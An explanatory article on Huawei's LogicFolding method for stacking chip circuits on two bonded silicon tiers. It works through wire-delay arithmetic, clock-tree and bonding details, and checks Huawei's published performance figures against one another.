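# Huawei's LogicFolding: how it stacks logic, memory and analog circuits

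## What is LogicFolding, and what did Huawei disclose?

LogicFolding is a chip design method that places the circuits of a single chip on two stacked layers of silicon instead of one. The Chinese electronics company Huawei announced it in May 2026 and launched a phone containing the first such chip in September. Huawei wants to shorten the wires inside the chip, which makes it faster and reduces its power use, and to fit more transistors in the same area. Chip designers normally do both by moving to a finer manufacturing process, but export controls prevent Huawei from using the finest processes.

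*A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He Tingbo, 2026) defines LogicFolding as a chip design method that divides digital, analog and memory circuits between "vertically stacked active tiers" to improve performance, power and area together. A tier is one layer of silicon carrying working transistors. The first LogicFolding chip has two tiers, and He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, expects later ones to have three, four or more.

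On a flat chip, circuits that work together may sit far apart, so signals take longer to travel between them. Splitting the layout in half, stacking the halves and connecting them vertically shortens many of those paths. *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (Li and Ma, 2026) summarises a release in which Huawei compares this to turning a single-storey apartment into a duplex, with the vertical connections as its elevators.

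LogicFolding can split a single functional unit across two tiers of silicon, so that neighbouring steps of the same calculation take place on different tiers. Other manufacturers already stack silicon, but they mostly keep each unit whole, for example with a processor on one tier and extra cache memory on another. He Tingbo writes that, to the circuit designer, the two tiers behave as one continuous fabric, and signals cross the boundary between them as if it were one more layer of wiring. In its first chip to use the method, Huawei folded only selected circuits where speed mattered most.

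### The parts of a chip

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. A few transistors wired together form a gate, which computes a simple function, such as turning its output on only when both inputs are on. Gates don't store past results, so designers place storage elements called flip-flops between groups of gates. Each flip-flop holds one bit and takes in a new one at every tick of the chip's clock. Between two ticks, a signal has to leave one flip-flop, pass through a chain of gates and wires, and settle at the next. The slowest chain is called the critical path, and it limits the clock frequency. At 2.75 GHz, the top speed of Huawei's 2025 phone chip, a signal has 364 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to travel from one flip-flop to the next.

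The wires lie above the transistors in layers of metal. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, identifies fourteen metal layers in that same 2025 chip, the Kirin 9030 Pro. The centres of neighbouring wires are 32.5 nanometres apart in the lowest layer, which connects transistors within a single gate, and 4,600 nanometres apart in the topmost layer.

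A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with its own rules for how small and how close together these features may be. Names such as "7 nm" once referred to a real dimension on the chip but now only label a generation, so nothing in the Kirin 9030 Pro's 7 nm-class process has to measure seven nanometres.

For decades, each finer process node made transistors faster but also increased the resistance of the wires. Halving a wire's width and height cuts its cross-section to a quarter, so a given length has four times the resistance. A wire also has capacitance, which means it must take up charge before its voltage changes. Resistance and capacitance together produce the RC delay, the time that the wire adds to the signal. Improvements in transistor speed also slowed. Once the electrons inside a transistor reach their maximum speed, the delay falls only in proportion to the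 length of their path, rather than to the square of the length as it did before. He Tingbo estimates that the delay from the nearest wires is now several times the transistor's own switching time. Ahmad and Wagner attribute a large share of a modern processor core's delay and energy use to driving long wires and to the buffers that refresh the signal along the way. Designers who cannot get better transistors can therefore still gain a good deal by shortening the wires.

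Phones use a system on a chip (SoC), which puts nearly everything on one piece of silicon. The Kirin 9030 Pro measures about 140 square millimetres. It contains nine general-purpose CPU cores, a graphics processor (GPU), an AI processor (NPU) and several caches, which are small, fast memories built from the same kind of transistors as the logic. An SoC also needs analog circuits, which work with continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros, for tasks such as sending signals off the chip. The phone's main memory sits in a separate package on top of the SoC. He Tingbo says a phone chip is a demanding first test because all the performance has to come from one chip running on a few watts.

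### Why Huawei cannot simply buy a finer process

Huawei designs chips but depends on other companies to manufacture them. Until late 2020 its main supplier was TSMC of Taiwan, the industry leader, and Ahmad and Wagner list Huawei and Apple among the first customers for TSMC's 5 nm-class process. Export controls ended that business. Huawei's advanced phone chips returned in 2023, made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The US Department of Commerce had put SMIC on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in December 2020. According to the law firm Thompson Hine's note *Commerce Publishes Additions to Entity List Including China's SMIC*, the government will by default refuse US suppliers a licence to sell SMIC items needed only for processes of 10 nm or below.

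The most important machine SMIC lacks is the EUV scanner, which prints circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML makes these scanners and categorically denies ever shipping one to China, as Liu (2026) reports in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Their light is too coarse to print the tightest wires directly, so SMIC turns each printed line into four through repeated processing steps. This works, but it adds cost and reduces precision. Ahmad and Wagner found that SMIC's N+3 process, used for the Kirin 9030 Pro, slightly exceeds the transistor density of TSMC's N6, which is several generations old. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, from TechInsights, another teardown firm, puts N+3 well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. In May 2026, Fortune's *Huawei touts chip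 breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* estimated the overall gap to TSMC at about five years.

The restrictions extend beyond EUV. In December 2024 BIS, the US agency that administers export controls, announced new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tools. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would also restrict sales of DUV machines to China (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Huawei is also cut off from the leading American design software, and a folded chip needs design tools that can handle two tiers at once. In her paper, He Tingbo openly cites "restricted access to the most advanced lithography tooling" as a motive and asks how a single chip can keep improving when the process stays the same.

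### What Huawei published, and when

On 25 May 2026, He Tingbo gave a keynote at ISCAS, an international circuits conference, in Shanghai. The same day she posted the paper on ChinaXiv, the preprint server of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It contained the definition of LogicFolding, a general theory of what she calls τ scaling, and results from a chip identified only as "Kirin 2026". By Huawei's count, transistor density rose from 155 to 238 million per square millimetre. The paper rounds this to a 55% gain, although the two figures give 53.5%. The maximum clock frequency rose by nearly 13%, to 3.1 GHz, and the wires on a representative processor core became about 30% shorter. He Tingbo also listed unsolved problems, including the design software, differences between the two wafers that supply the tiers, and the electrical drawbacks of the vertical connections. The keynote produced the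 headline that Huawei expects density "equivalent" to a 1.4 nm process by 2031, but that equivalence depends heavily on how density is calculated.

The second version of the paper, dated 3 July, added the test temperature and voltage, which were missing from the May text. Deng (2026), in *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says*, reports that the new chip ran at 0.9 volts in a comparison with the Kirin 9030 Pro at 25 °C. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* adds that the older chip needed 1.1 volts for the same performance, and that the core's area shrank to 62.5% of its predecessor's. TechSoda calls these mass-production data but reports in the same article that the chip is still in hardware testing. Some of what the press treated as new in July was already in the May text. For example, TrendForce's *Huawei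 Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* highlights a plan to use LogicFolding in an AI chip around 2030, which He Tingbo had set out in the first version.

The revision also changed the meaning of one prominent number. In May, the abstract claimed a 41% gain in power efficiency. In July, He Tingbo's *A time scaling theory for multi-layer electronic systems* claimed a 41% reduction in power at equal performance. A 41% efficiency gain means 1.41 times as much work per unit of energy, so the same work takes about 29% less power. A 41% power cut means about 1.69 times as much work per unit of energy (1/0.59).

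Huawei's other July figures fit the second reading. If power falls to 0.59 of its old value and area to 0.625, power density (power per unit of area) falls to 0.59/0.625 = 0.944 of its old value, which matches the 5.6% drop Deng reports. Under the May wording, power density would have risen by about 13%. The July wording is therefore probably correct, but all of these figures come from Huawei, so the check shows only that they are consistent with one another.

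The third posting, of 4 September, addressed the concern that two tiers of transistors in the footprint of one might overheat. He Tingbo (2026), in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, answered that on a chip "it is the travel that burns the majority of the energy", and that shorter wires therefore reduce heat. The paper also extended the power comparison from the CPU to other parts of the chip. TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) lists power reductions at equal performance of 66% for the NPU, 58% for the GPU and 41% for the CPU's performance core.

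Three days later, on 7 September, Huawei launched the Mate XT 2, a phone that folds in three, with a processor called the Kirin 9050 Pro. People's Daily's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) describes it as the first high-performance processor to use logic folding. The papers call this chip Kirin 2026. Li and Ma give the same density figures, three power reductions and baseline for the Kirin 9050 Pro as He Tingbo's papers do. Li (2026) points out in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* that the launch was the idea's first commercial test and allowed outsiders to buy the chip and open it.

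All three postings are preprints whose only author, He Tingbo, runs the business that sells the chip. ChinaXiv lists the May paper's peer-review status as "awaiting review". That paper is labeled a perspective, and it argues for a direction and lists results without saying how many chips Huawei tested or how much they varied. The papers are the best source for what Huawei intended and how the method works, but their performance figures are Huawei's own measurements of its product against its previous one.

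### τ scaling, the programme around it

LogicFolding is one technique in a broader programme that Huawei calls the Tau Scaling Law, or τ scaling. The τ stands for a time constant, which CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, explains as roughly how quickly a signal can swing from one state to another. Huawei proposes that the industry measure progress by how much it reduces such delays instead of by transistor size. Huawei (2026) divides the programme into four levels and places LogicFolding at the second.

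| Level | Delay to reduce | Huawei's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor (device) | Switching time, including the effect of the nearest wires | Lower resistance and stray capacitance |
| Circuit | RC delay along signal paths | LogicFolding |
| Chip | Time for computation and memory access | Joint design of software, architecture and silicon |
| System | Time for messages between processors | UnifiedBus, a single protocol for linking them |

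He Tingbo writes the relation between the levels as τ = f(τ_transistor, τ_circuit, τ_chip, τ_system). She does not specify the function f, so the equation means that the delay of the whole depends on the delays of the parts, but it can't be used to calculate a prediction. A second formula, τₙ₊₁ = τₙ/α, describes progress from one generation to the next. She puts α at about 1.3 per year for phones and at up to 10 for AI workloads.

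The phone figure is hard to reconcile with Huawei's plan to raise clock speed from 3.1 GHz in 2026 to 4 GHz in 2029, or about 9% a year. Most of a yearly factor of 1.3 would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from memory access or software, but He Tingbo does not break it down. The "law" is closer to a design philosophy with targets, and Ahmad and Wagner note that engineers outside Huawei already call it system-technology co-optimization.

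Huawei often says that it designed and mass-produced 381 chips under its τ scaling programme between May 2020 and May 2026, but none of them was folded. In its release, Huawei names the Kirin of autumn 2026 as the first to adopt LogicFolding, and He Tingbo's table of earlier Kirin processors lists the 2023, 2024 and 2025 models as "planar" (single-tier). Ahmad and Wagner confirmed this for the 2025 model when they took it apart. The 381 chips may well show that Huawei's engineers learned to reduce delay by other means, but the first folded chip Huawei sold was the Kirin 9050 Pro.

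## Why does folding logic shorten wires and make a chip faster?

A folded chip can run faster because its slowest signals have less wire to cross within a clock cycle. According to the July paper, translated into Chinese in *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文* (ZeR0, 2026), Huawei built the Kirin 2026 on the same process node as its predecessor, the Kirin 9030 Pro. Its gates should therefore be no faster, so the gain has to come from shorter wires, a better clock or changes to the circuit design. Huawei's figures allow a rough check of whether shorter wires could account for it.

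### One critical path, flat and folded

Suppose a CPU core running at 2.75 GHz has one clock cycle, or 364 picoseconds, to finish one step of a calculation and deliver the result to the far side of the core. The times below are round numbers for illustration, not Huawei's.

1. The clock ticks, and the first flip-flop (also called a register) puts its stored bit on its output. This takes 40 picoseconds.
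2. The signal passes through a chain of gates joined by short wires. Each gate has to switch before the next one can, which takes 200 picoseconds in all.
3. The result crosses the core on a long wire, which takes 80 picoseconds.
4. The signal reaches the second flip-flop and has to hold steady for 20 picoseconds before the next tick, or the flip-flop may read it wrongly.
5. The last 24 picoseconds are a safety allowance, mostly because the clock doesn't reach both flip-flops at exactly the same moment.

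To fold this path, the designer moves the circuits at the far end of the long wire to the other tier, directly above or below the circuits at the near end. The signal now passes through the metal layers to the surface where the two tiers meet, crosses a copper connection and continues to the remaining gates and the second flip-flop. The flip-flops and gates take as long as before, so any change in delay comes from the wire.

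*Huawei's Tau Scaling Law* (Global Semi Research, 2026) puts the vertical route at tens of micrometres, while the flat route it replaces runs hundreds of micrometres or even millimetres. *韬定律，细节再公开* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency Cailian (财联社), similarly describes the vertical route as about ten times shorter.

### How a wire's delay depends on its length

Let r be a wire's resistance per micrometre and c its capacitance per micrometre. The charge that fills the capacitance at distance x has to pass through all the resistance before that point, which is r·x. Adding this up along a wire of length L gives a delay of about

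½ · r · c · L²

A wire twice as long has twice the resistance and twice the capacitance, so its delay is four times as long. Simpler accounts, such as BestHub's, give the delay as r·c·L², which treats all the resistance and capacitance as if they were in one place. That doubles the calculated delay, but it still grows with the square of the length.

A fairly thin wire with a resistance of 10 ohms per micrometre and a capacitance of 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre has a delay of 10 picoseconds if it is 100 micrometres long. At 400 micrometres, the delay is 160 picoseconds, nearly half the clock period.

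Designers avoid this by inserting repeaters, which are gates that do nothing except receive the signal and send it on at full strength. If n repeaters, each with a delay t, drive n equal stretches of wire, the total delay is

n · t + ½ · r · c · L² / n

More repeaters reduce the delay of the wire but add their own. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, and it then comes to L · √(2·r·c·t), which is proportional to the length and not to its square. With a repeater delay of 10 picoseconds, the best choice for the 400-micrometre wire is four repeaters. They take 40 picoseconds and the wire takes another 40, which gives the 80 picoseconds in the example above, or 0.2 picoseconds per micrometre. (This treats the repeater's delay as fixed, although in reality it also depends on the wire that the repeater drives.)

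The time saved by shortening a wire therefore depends on whether the wire has repeaters. If a wire becomes 29% shorter, its delay falls by half without repeaters but only by 29% with them. Since designers normally put repeaters on long wires, 29% is the safer estimate for a critical path. The shorter wire also needs fewer repeaters, which frees some area and saves some power.

A finer process also shortens wires, but it makes them thinner, which folding does not. If a new process shrinks every dimension to 0.7 of its old value, L² falls by half, but the thinner wire has twice the resistance per micrometre, so its delay without repeaters stays the same.

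### How much shorter do the wires get?

In the ideal case, folding a square block of circuits onto two tiers shortens its edge-to-edge wires by 29%. A block with side s has an area of s². If half of its circuits move to a second tier, each tier needs only s²/2, so the side shrinks to s/√2, or 0.707s. This assumes an even split and vertical connections that take up no room, and it applies only to wires whose length depends on the size of the block.

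In May, He Tingbo reported a reduction of about 30% for "a representative processing core", which is almost exactly the ideal. Her September paper gives a lower figure for typical cores. TrendForce reports reductions of about 20% in those cores and up to 70% on some critical paths.

The May figure probably described only the wires that carry the clock. Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026), a report on the keynote, applies the 30% reduction to "clock tree wire lengths". The September paper also lists clock wiring separately, and Cailian's report gives a 28% reduction for it in one processing block. If the May figure covers only clock wiring, 20% is the better figure for all the wiring in a core.

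That 20% is consistent with Huawei's figure for the core's footprint, which shrank to 62.5% of its predecessor's. In a layout that shrinks evenly, wire length scales with the square root of area. The square root of 0.625 is 0.79, so the wires would be about 21% shorter. The two figures may not describe the same core, but they suggest that the average saving is roughly what a smaller footprint produces by itself.

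A 70% reduction in wire length requires deliberate placement and is possible only for paths that used to span a long distance. If two units, each 300 micrometres wide, sit side by side, a wire between their centres is 300 micrometres long. With one unit moved on top of the other, the signal might travel 20 micrometres vertically and 70 micrometres sideways, for a total of 90, which is 70% less.

Tian Feng, an outside commentator interviewed in 上海证券报's *华为何庭波再发韬定律论文，大咖系统解读* (2026), summarises the result as distances shortened by 20 to 70%. The 20% is an average and the 70% is a maximum reached on some paths, so the two figures are not the ends of a typical range, and readers can't tell from them how many paths came close to 70%.

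A little evidence from outside Huawei suggests that savings near the ideal are possible. TrendForce reports that researchers at Peking University tested their own 3D design software on open-source chip designs and reduced total wire length by 30%. The baseline was conventional design software, so better placement may account for part of the reduction.

### A smaller clock tree

The clock signal has to reach every flip-flop in a core. One source cannot drive them all, so designers distribute the signal through a branching clock tree, with buffers that restore it at each stage. Huawei counted about 43,600 of these buffers in one processing block before folding.

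Two flip-flops on different branches receive the same tick at slightly different times, a difference called clock skew. If the tick reaches the receiving flip-flop 10 picoseconds early, the signal has 10 picoseconds less to get there. Designers have to allow for the worst case, so the example path above sets aside 24 picoseconds. Long branches with many buffers tend to make skew worse because no two buffers have exactly the same delay.

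Folding fits the flip-flops into a smaller footprint, so the clock tree can have shorter branches. In May, He Tingbo reported over 50% fewer clock buffers and 25% less skew on the representative core. In the September figures that 财联社 reports, the buffer count fell 56%, from 43,600 to 19,000.

The number of buffers fell by twice as much as the length of the clock wiring, which may be due to how the clock tree branches. If every buffer drives two more, the last level contains about half of all the buffers, so a core small enough to need one less level uses only about half as many.

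The direct effect on speed is modest. If the whole 24-picosecond allowance in the example were skew, a 25% reduction would save 6 picoseconds and raise the clock frequency by less than 2%.

Folding also creates a new timing problem. The two tiers come from different silicon wafers, and transistors on different wafers vary more than transistors on the same one. He Tingbo writes that this variation affects clock distribution and hold-time margins most. The hold time is the short period after a clock tick when a flip-flop's input must stay unchanged. If a new signal arrives too soon, it can overwrite the bit the flip-flop is still reading. Slowing the clock does not fix this, and shorter wires can make it worse.

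Huawei also adjusts the skew after manufacturing, when it can tell how fast each part of the chip is. He Tingbo says this adjustment "independently" adds more than 5% to performance, but doesn't describe the circuit. Such schemes generally delay the clock slightly at the end of a slow path, which gives the signal more time and leaves less for the next step. Designers can do the same on a flat chip, so this gain is not strictly a benefit of folding, although variation between wafers gives a folded chip more to correct.

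### An on-chip network on two tiers

Cores, caches, the graphics processor and the AI processor exchange data through a shared set of wires and switches called a network-on-chip. Its routes can cross most of the chip. These long, wide bundles of wires need many repeaters, so they are good candidates for folding.

Huawei built a high-speed data path for this network across both tiers. He Tingbo reports that its footprint fell by 55% and that its power supply became more stable.

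Most of the 55% reduction in footprint comes from stacking itself, because overlapping tiers share the same footprint. Cutting the data path into two equal halves and stacking them would have reduced the footprint by 50%. If the split is even, a 55% reduction means each tier takes up 45% of the original area, or 90% in total. The network would then use about 10% less silicon than before, perhaps because it needs fewer repeaters. The smaller footprint also leaves room for other circuits and shortens the routes around it, but He Tingbo gives no figure for how much faster data now crosses the chip.

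### From 2.75 to 3.1 GHz

The performance core's frequency rose from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz, a gain of 12.7% that Huawei rounds to 13%. The top frequency was 2.6 GHz in 2023 and 2.65 GHz in 2024. TechSoda points out that the new chip gained 0.35 GHz in one generation, compared with 0.15 GHz across the previous three. He Tingbo writes that the frequency "returns" to 3.1 GHz, so Huawei had reached this speed before.

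The July revision adds that Huawei measured the gain at room temperature and 1.1 volts. The older chip also ran at 1.1 volts in Huawei's power comparison, so a higher voltage probably does not explain the gain. Huawei can instead keep the old performance and lower the voltage to save power, but it cannot get the full performance gain and the full power saving at once.

At 3.1 GHz, a signal has 323 picoseconds, 41 fewer than before. The table below shows what happens to the example path if its long wire becomes 29% or 70% shorter, assuming that a signal takes 4 picoseconds to cross between the tiers, the same as for 20 micrometres of flat wire.

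| Step (times in picoseconds) | Flat | Long wire 29% shorter | Long wire 70% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flip-flop | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Gates and short wires | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Long wire with repeaters | 80 | 57 | 24 |
| Crossing between tiers | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Second flip-flop | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Clock allowance | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 364 | 345 | 312 |
| Highest clock frequency | 2.75 GHz | 2.90 GHz | 3.21 GHz |

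In this example, the long wire would have to be about 57% shorter for the path to reach 3.1 GHz through wire shortening alone. That is within the range Huawei reports for its critical paths, but well above its 20% average.

If the clock adjustment's 5% is a gain in frequency and forms part of the 13%, everything else contributed about 7% (1.127/1.05 = 1.073), and the wire in the example would have to become only about 37% shorter. Huawei doesn't make clear whether the 5% is part of the 13%, so folding could account for anywhere from roughly half of the gain to nearly all of it.

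A designer also has to speed up more than the slowest path, because the next slowest then limits the frequency. To go from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz, Huawei had to speed up every path in the core that took between 323 and 364 picoseconds. Some of these paths probably contained many gates and little wire, so folding would hardly have helped them. Engineers would have had to rearrange the gates in those paths, use faster transistors or shift the clock.

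Huawei's comparison cannot separate these effects, because it is between two successive products, and a new processor generation usually brings other design changes. A cleaner test would be to build the same core twice on the same process, once flat and once folded, and measure both. Until someone publishes such a test, the example shows only that a 13% gain is physically plausible.

Phone performance also depends on more than clock frequency. 快科技's *主频5GHz麒麟不远了！余承东：会有更多华为手机采用基于韬定律的芯片* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, links the 12.7% rise to the Kirin 9050 Pro but takes the 3.1 GHz figure from Huawei's published roadmap. The report also quotes Huawei executive Yu Chengdong as saying that the Mate 90 phone's overall performance improved by 31%. A 12.7% faster clock cannot account for the whole 31% gain, so much of it presumably comes from other parts of the chip and from software.

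Clock frequency matters most for the CPU's performance core, which often has to finish one step before it can start the next. Graphics and AI processors can spread their work over more units, and Huawei can add those units in the space that folding creates. Tian Feng told Shanghai Securities News that this is why the CPU core benefits only from the shorter wires.

### When is a fold worth making?

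Every vertical connection has its own resistance and capacitance, so it delays the signal as well. A TSV, a vertical conductor that passes through the silicon itself, also needs a zone around it in which designers cannot place gates. Folding a path only makes sense if it saves more time than the connections add. He Tingbo expresses this as an inequality:

τ_benefit (effective silicon area + wire length reduction) > τ_penalty (vertical interconnect RC)

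This is more a rule of thumb than a formula, because the terms on the left are an area and a length, and He Tingbo does not say how to convert them into time. For a single path, though, a designer can easily apply the rule by comparing the estimated delay of the wire that the fold removes with the delay of the crossing.

In the example above, a crossing between the tiers adds as much delay as 20 micrometres of flat wire. A 400-micrometre wire that becomes 29% shorter loses 117 micrometres, almost six times that length. A 50-micrometre wire shortened by the same proportion loses less than 15 micrometres, so it becomes slower overall. With these numbers, a wire that crosses between the tiers must start out at least about 68 micrometres long for a 29% reduction to offset the added delay.

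Folding shortens the long wires between groups of gates, but not the short wires within each group. If two neighbouring gates are joined by a wire 2 micrometres long, moving one of them to the other tier replaces that wire with the equivalent of 20 micrometres. Keeping both on the same tier leaves them just as far apart, because folding does not make gates smaller and bring them closer together, as a finer process would.

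By the same reasoning, each additional tier shortens the wires by less. In the ideal case, the side of a block is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tiers. Going from one tier to two shortens the long wires by 29%. A third tier shortens them by a further 18%, and a fourth by a further 13%. Each tier also adds crossings, so He Tingbo writes that designers have to justify folding "layer by layer".

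She considers the condition met for critical paths in phone chips and for memory, but adds that this depends on the workload. It also depends on the spacing of the vertical connections, which is 1.5 micrometres in the Kirin 2026. Closer spacing lets a signal cross nearer to its destination, so shorter wires become worth folding.

The first chip folds only key critical paths, a choice He Tingbo calls "deliberately conservative". The limited number of connections also forces designers to choose which paths to fold. Cailian reports about 500,000 connections per square millimetre, and TrendForce reports that 10 to 15% of them carry signals. At Huawei's stated density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, that leaves one signal connection for every 3,000 to 5,000 transistors.

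Selective folding also makes the core's smaller footprint harder to interpret. If the core's circuits stayed the same size and its footprint fell by 37.5%, at least 37.5% of the circuits, by area, must have moved to the other tier. Those circuits may not have been logic gates, because a processor core also contains a good deal of cache memory. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, cites a teardown that found mostly cache and input/output circuits on the lower tier, so it is unclear how much of the logic Huawei folded.

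## How are the two tiers joined?

Huawei joins the two tiers by hybrid bonding, which presses two finished silicon surfaces together so that their insulating layers stick and their copper pads fuse without solder. The bonding pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring pads, is 1.5 micrometres in the Kirin 2026.

Solder cannot make connections this close together. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes Intel's tests of solder bumps at a 25-micrometre pitch. Below that pitch, each bump contains so little solder that short circuits and broken connections become much more likely. A square millimetre has room for 1,600 connections at a 25-micrometre pitch and about 444,000 at 1.5 micrometres.

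In theory, a manufacturer could get even finer connections by building the second layer of transistors directly on top of the first, a method called sequential 3D integration. But He Tingbo writes in the July paper, which ZeR0 translated, that the heat of making the upper transistors can easily degrade the lower ones. With hybrid bonding, the manufacturer finishes both tiers separately and then needs only moderate heat to join them.

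### From two wafers to one stack

Factories make chips on round silicon wafers, usually 300 millimetres across, that hold hundreds of chips each. Huawei uses wafer-to-wafer bonding, in which the manufacturer joins two whole wafers and then cuts them into chips. The chips on both wafers must therefore have the same size and spacing. In die-to-wafer bonding, the main alternative, a machine places chips onto a wafer one at a time. This lets the manufacturer discard faulty chips before bonding, but the machine has to align every chip separately.

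TechSoda quotes B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University, who attributes Huawei's choice to tighter export controls on die-to-wafer machines. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* that China's largest chip equipment makers are buying their way into hybrid bonding.

He Tingbo's May paper lists what the bonding process achieved but does not give the recipe. The standard industrial process has seven steps.

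1. The manufacturer covers each finished wafer with a last layer of insulator, usually silicon oxide or a similar compound, and sets copper pads into it. The pads connect to the top metal wires beneath them.
2. A polishing machine flattens the surface until its roughness is below a nanometre. It leaves the copper a few nanometres lower than the insulator.
3. A plasma, which is an electrically charged gas, makes the insulator's surface reactive. A rinse with water then covers it with pairs of oxygen and hydrogen atoms that readily stick to those on the other wafer.
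4. The bonding machine turns one wafer over so that the polished surfaces face each other. It finds alignment marks on both wafers and moves one of them until the marks line up.
5. The machine pushes the wafers together at the centre. The insulators stick at room temperature, and the contact spreads to the edge within seconds. The copper pads don't touch yet.
6. An oven heats the pair to a few hundred degrees Celsius, a step called annealing. The insulators form strong chemical bonds, while the copper expands, closes the gap and fuses.
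7. The manufacturer grinds and etches away most of the silicon on the back of one wafer, adds metal and solder bumps there for connections to the outside, and cuts the stack into chips.

Annealing closes the gap because copper expands far more than the insulator around it. A copper pad one micrometre deep grows by about 5 nanometres when heated by 300 °C (17 millionths per degree × 300 degrees × 1 micrometre), while silicon oxide hardly grows. Two facing pads can therefore close a gap of about 10 nanometres. The pads never meet if polishing leaves a wider gap, and copper that sticks out holds the insulators apart.

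A 300-millimetre wafer can hold about 31 billion pads at a pitch of 1.5 micrometres, and a single operation has to join every pad the design uses to its counterpart.

### What the bonds and the TSVs carry

After these steps, the metal layers of both tiers face each other in the middle of the stack, with silicon on both outer sides. A signal can pass from one tier's wires to the other's through a copper bond without crossing any silicon. Power and data from outside the chip must cross the silicon of one tier through TSVs. An outside explainer on longform.social also describes the bonds as carrying the signals between the tiers and the TSVs as carrying only power and outside connections.

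He Tingbo doesn't say in the May paper what the TSVs carry, but she writes that hybrid bonding connects the critical-path gates on the two tiers, which fits this division. However, most of the bonds carry no signals either. According to Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026), she compared the vertical connections to 50 million elevators, of which only 5 to 10 million carry signals and the rest balance the power supply between the tiers. Current from outside presumably enters through the TSVs, feeds the tier they pass through and continues to the other tier through the bonds.

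There is also an electrical reason to keep fast signals out of the TSVs. A TSV is a copper rod inside a thin insulating sleeve, surrounded by silicon, and this arrangement stores a lot of charge. Its capacitance is about

C = 2π · ε · L / ln(r₂/r₁)

where L is the length of the rod, r₁ and r₂ are the inner and outer radius of the sleeve, and ε describes the insulator. For a rod 1.5 micrometres wide and 15 micrometres long with a sleeve of silicon oxide 0.1 micrometres thick, the result is about 26 femtofarads. That is as much as 130 micrometres of the flat wire in the earlier examples. Only the width comes from Huawei's specifications, so this is a rough estimate, but a pair of bonded pads probably adds less than one femtofarad.

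He Tingbo published the following specifications in May.

| Feature | Huawei's figure |
|---|---|
| Bonding pitch in the Kirin 2026 | 1.5 micrometres |
| Overlay (misalignment between pads that should meet) | Under 0.5 micrometres |
| TSV diameter | Under 1.5 micrometres |
| Keep-out zone around a TSV | Under 1.5 micrometres |
| TSV pitch | Under 6 micrometres |
| TSV failure rate | Under 100 per million |
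| TSV repair rate | 99.9% |

Most of these figures are limits, so the actual values may be considerably better. Huawei is also their only source. The analyst firm Futurum Group, responding to the May announcement in *Does Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership*, calls a 1.5-micrometre pitch in production "a significant technical assertion".

Manufacturers typically make TSV holes about ten times as deep as they are wide, so a TSV 1.5 micrometres wide suggests that the silicon is no more than about 15 micrometres thick. A new wafer is about 775 micrometres thick, so thinning would remove about 98% of it.

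Unlike the bonds, which lie above the wiring, TSVs also take space away from transistors. As the stack cools after manufacturing, the copper in a TSV shrinks more than the silicon and strains it. Strain changes how transistors behave, so designers leave a keep-out zone around each TSV empty. A 6-micrometre pitch allows one TSV for every 36 square micrometres. If the keep-out zone is a ring 1.5 micrometres wide around a TSV of the same width, they occupy a circle 4.5 micrometres across, or 44% of that area. If the 1.5 micrometres already include the TSV, the loss is 5%. He Tingbo does not specify which she means. Either way, designers have good reason to use TSVs sparingly and to cluster them where the chip needs power or outside connections.

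TSVs can also block wiring. In the Kirin 2026, they end just one level below the top metal, so they probably take up space in most of the wiring layers. He Tingbo plans to end them at the sixth metal layer, M6, and expects this to free over 30% of the routing space in the upper layers.

At 100 failures per million, a chip with one million TSVs would have an average of 100 faulty ones. Huawei's remedy is what He Tingbo calls "smart redundancy", presumably spare connections that can replace broken ones. If the repair rate means that Huawei can fix 99.9% of the faulty TSVs, an average of 0.1 would remain per chip, and nearly one chip in ten would still have a fault.

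That would not fit the "~100%" yield in the same list. The actual failure rate may be well below the limit, or the chip may have far fewer than a million TSVs. Many of the remaining faults could also be harmless, because a power TSV has neighbours that carry the same current.

With more than two tiers, the TSVs will probably have to carry signals too. Only two tiers can face each other, so a third has to attach to the back of one of them, and its signals have to cross silicon. At the limits Huawei gives, only one TSV fits for every sixteen bonds, which would make folding across the second boundary much coarser. Bonding each new tier also reheats the tiers below it, so He Tingbo counts lower-temperature bonding among the advances that three or more tiers depend on.

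### The gear ratio

A chip benefits from closely spaced bonds only if its wires can reach them. He Tingbo therefore compares the bonding pitch with the pitch of the top metal wires, which she puts at about 720 nanometres. The gear ratio is the bonding pitch divided by the wire pitch, so for the Kirin 2026 it is 1.5 µm / 0.72 µm, or about 2.1.

At that ratio, there are about two top-metal wires for every row of pads. On a grid with the wires' spacing, each pad takes up the area of 2.1² ≈ 4.3 cells, compared with nine at a ratio of 3. At a ratio of 1, there is one pad per cell, so a wire can connect to a pad directly above it almost anywhere.

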